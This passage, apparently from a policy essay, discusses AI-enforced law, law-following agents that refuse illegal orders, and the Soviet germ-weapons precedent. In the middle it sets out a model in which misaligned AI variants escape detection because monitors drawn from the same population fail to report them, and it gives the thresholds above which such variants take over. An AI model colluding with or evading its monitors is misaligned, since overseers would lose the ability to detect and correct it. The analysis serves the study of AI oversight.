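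The amount of control needed depends on the size of the gap. Removing 1.5% of outlaws' resources a year is ordinary policing. Removing 86% a year would probably require watching nearly every payment and every large computer, which no government could do without powers that most people would fear. A narrower mandate creates a smaller gap, so it reduces both the need for intrusive policing and the burden on firms. Legislators who want a broad mandate should count the policing it would require among its drawbacks.

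Enforcement by AI could also make governments more dangerous. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that a government staffed by "AI henchmen", agents that obey every order, would be much more prone to tyranny. A police officer might refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that only does what its principal wants would carry it out. They propose that the law should require agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders and methods. Programmers would not have to translate every law into code, because leading AI systems can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability.

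Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) explains that lawsuits and prosecutions are a weak check on officials because of immunity rules, pardons and the government's greater resources. Participants disagreed about how well liability would restrain private firms that use AI agents, but few disputed that it would deter governments' AI agents less than their human agents. The workshop report also lists "perfect enforcement" among the risks of automating compliance. Societies usually let some minor offences go, and a system that punished every one might be intolerable even if each punishment was legal.

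Law-following agents would make it safer to give police AI a standing authorisation, because they would refuse illegal orders to use it against political opponents. They would not remove the disadvantage that Barten and Martin describe, because they would obey laws that outlaws break. They might also fail to follow the law in practice. According to the workshop report, developers do not yet know how to make AI reliably do what its principal intends. Making it reliably obey the law may be no easier. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before entrusting them with power.

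The same idea could help with outlaw states, which police can't reach. According to *Law-Following AI 3*, AI agents that will break the law for their principals make it harder for countries to believe one another's promises about using advanced AI. A government whose agents refused to break a treaty might be easier to trust, provided its rivals could check that they would refuse.

Using the same AI as both enforcer and suspect is also dangerous. Mohseni models a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant 80% of the time and take half its resources, so it loses 40% on average. That is more than the 20% it gains by being selfish, so misaligned variants die out.

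If monitors come from the population they watch, some are misaligned too and report nothing. Misaligned variants then die out only while they make up less than half of that population. If honest monitors catch only 50% of cases, the limit falls to a fifth, and above it misaligned variants take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population. A police force that bought its AI from the same developer as the banks would be going against this advice. Human investigators are slower, but they certainly come from outside, which is a good reason to keep some of them even where AI does most of the work.

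### The biological weapons precedent

Governments faced a similar choice with germ weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American military research on them to defence, such as vaccines. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, along with Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but allows work for protective purposes. It did not provide for routine inspections.

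The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

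For about twenty years, then, the United States obeyed a rule that its most powerful rival broke, without any obvious harm to its security. The main reason is that American nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack. Germ weapons were also slow, unpredictable and of doubtful use on a battlefield, and Nixon's advisers worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States didn't have to copy the Soviet programme because it could do without germ weapons and kept the right to study defences. That supports exempting defence from a mandate, and it suggests that one-sided restraint is safest when the restrained side has another way to protect itself.

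The precedent is much less encouraging about stopping outlaws. A treaty, a public accident and years of suspicion did not stop the programme. Outsiders learned of it from an insider, and Russia's leaders acknowledged it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A state that secretly removed people from its military AI might be just as hard to catch, since software is easier to hide than fermentation tanks.

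The Soviet programme cost money and earned none, so its cheating did not compound. AI that runs businesses without people could earn more each year and reinvest it. Twenty years of undetected cheating would multiply the cheater's odds by about seven at a gap of 0.1, and by about 22,000 at a gap of 0.5. Nuclear weapons could deter leaders in Moscow, who had cities to lose, but they are no use against a criminal group hidden among ordinary people or an AI system with copies in a dozen countries. The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons in a war with the United States, so nobody knows whether American defences would have been good enough.

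Defensive research could look like cheating. In the late 1990s the CIA had a contractor build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study it, and some critics thought this broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The line is harder to draw for AI. Software that finds weaknesses in a bank's network so engineers can fix them can also find weaknesses in other networks, and an inspector might not be able to tell whether it was meant for defense or attack until someone used it.
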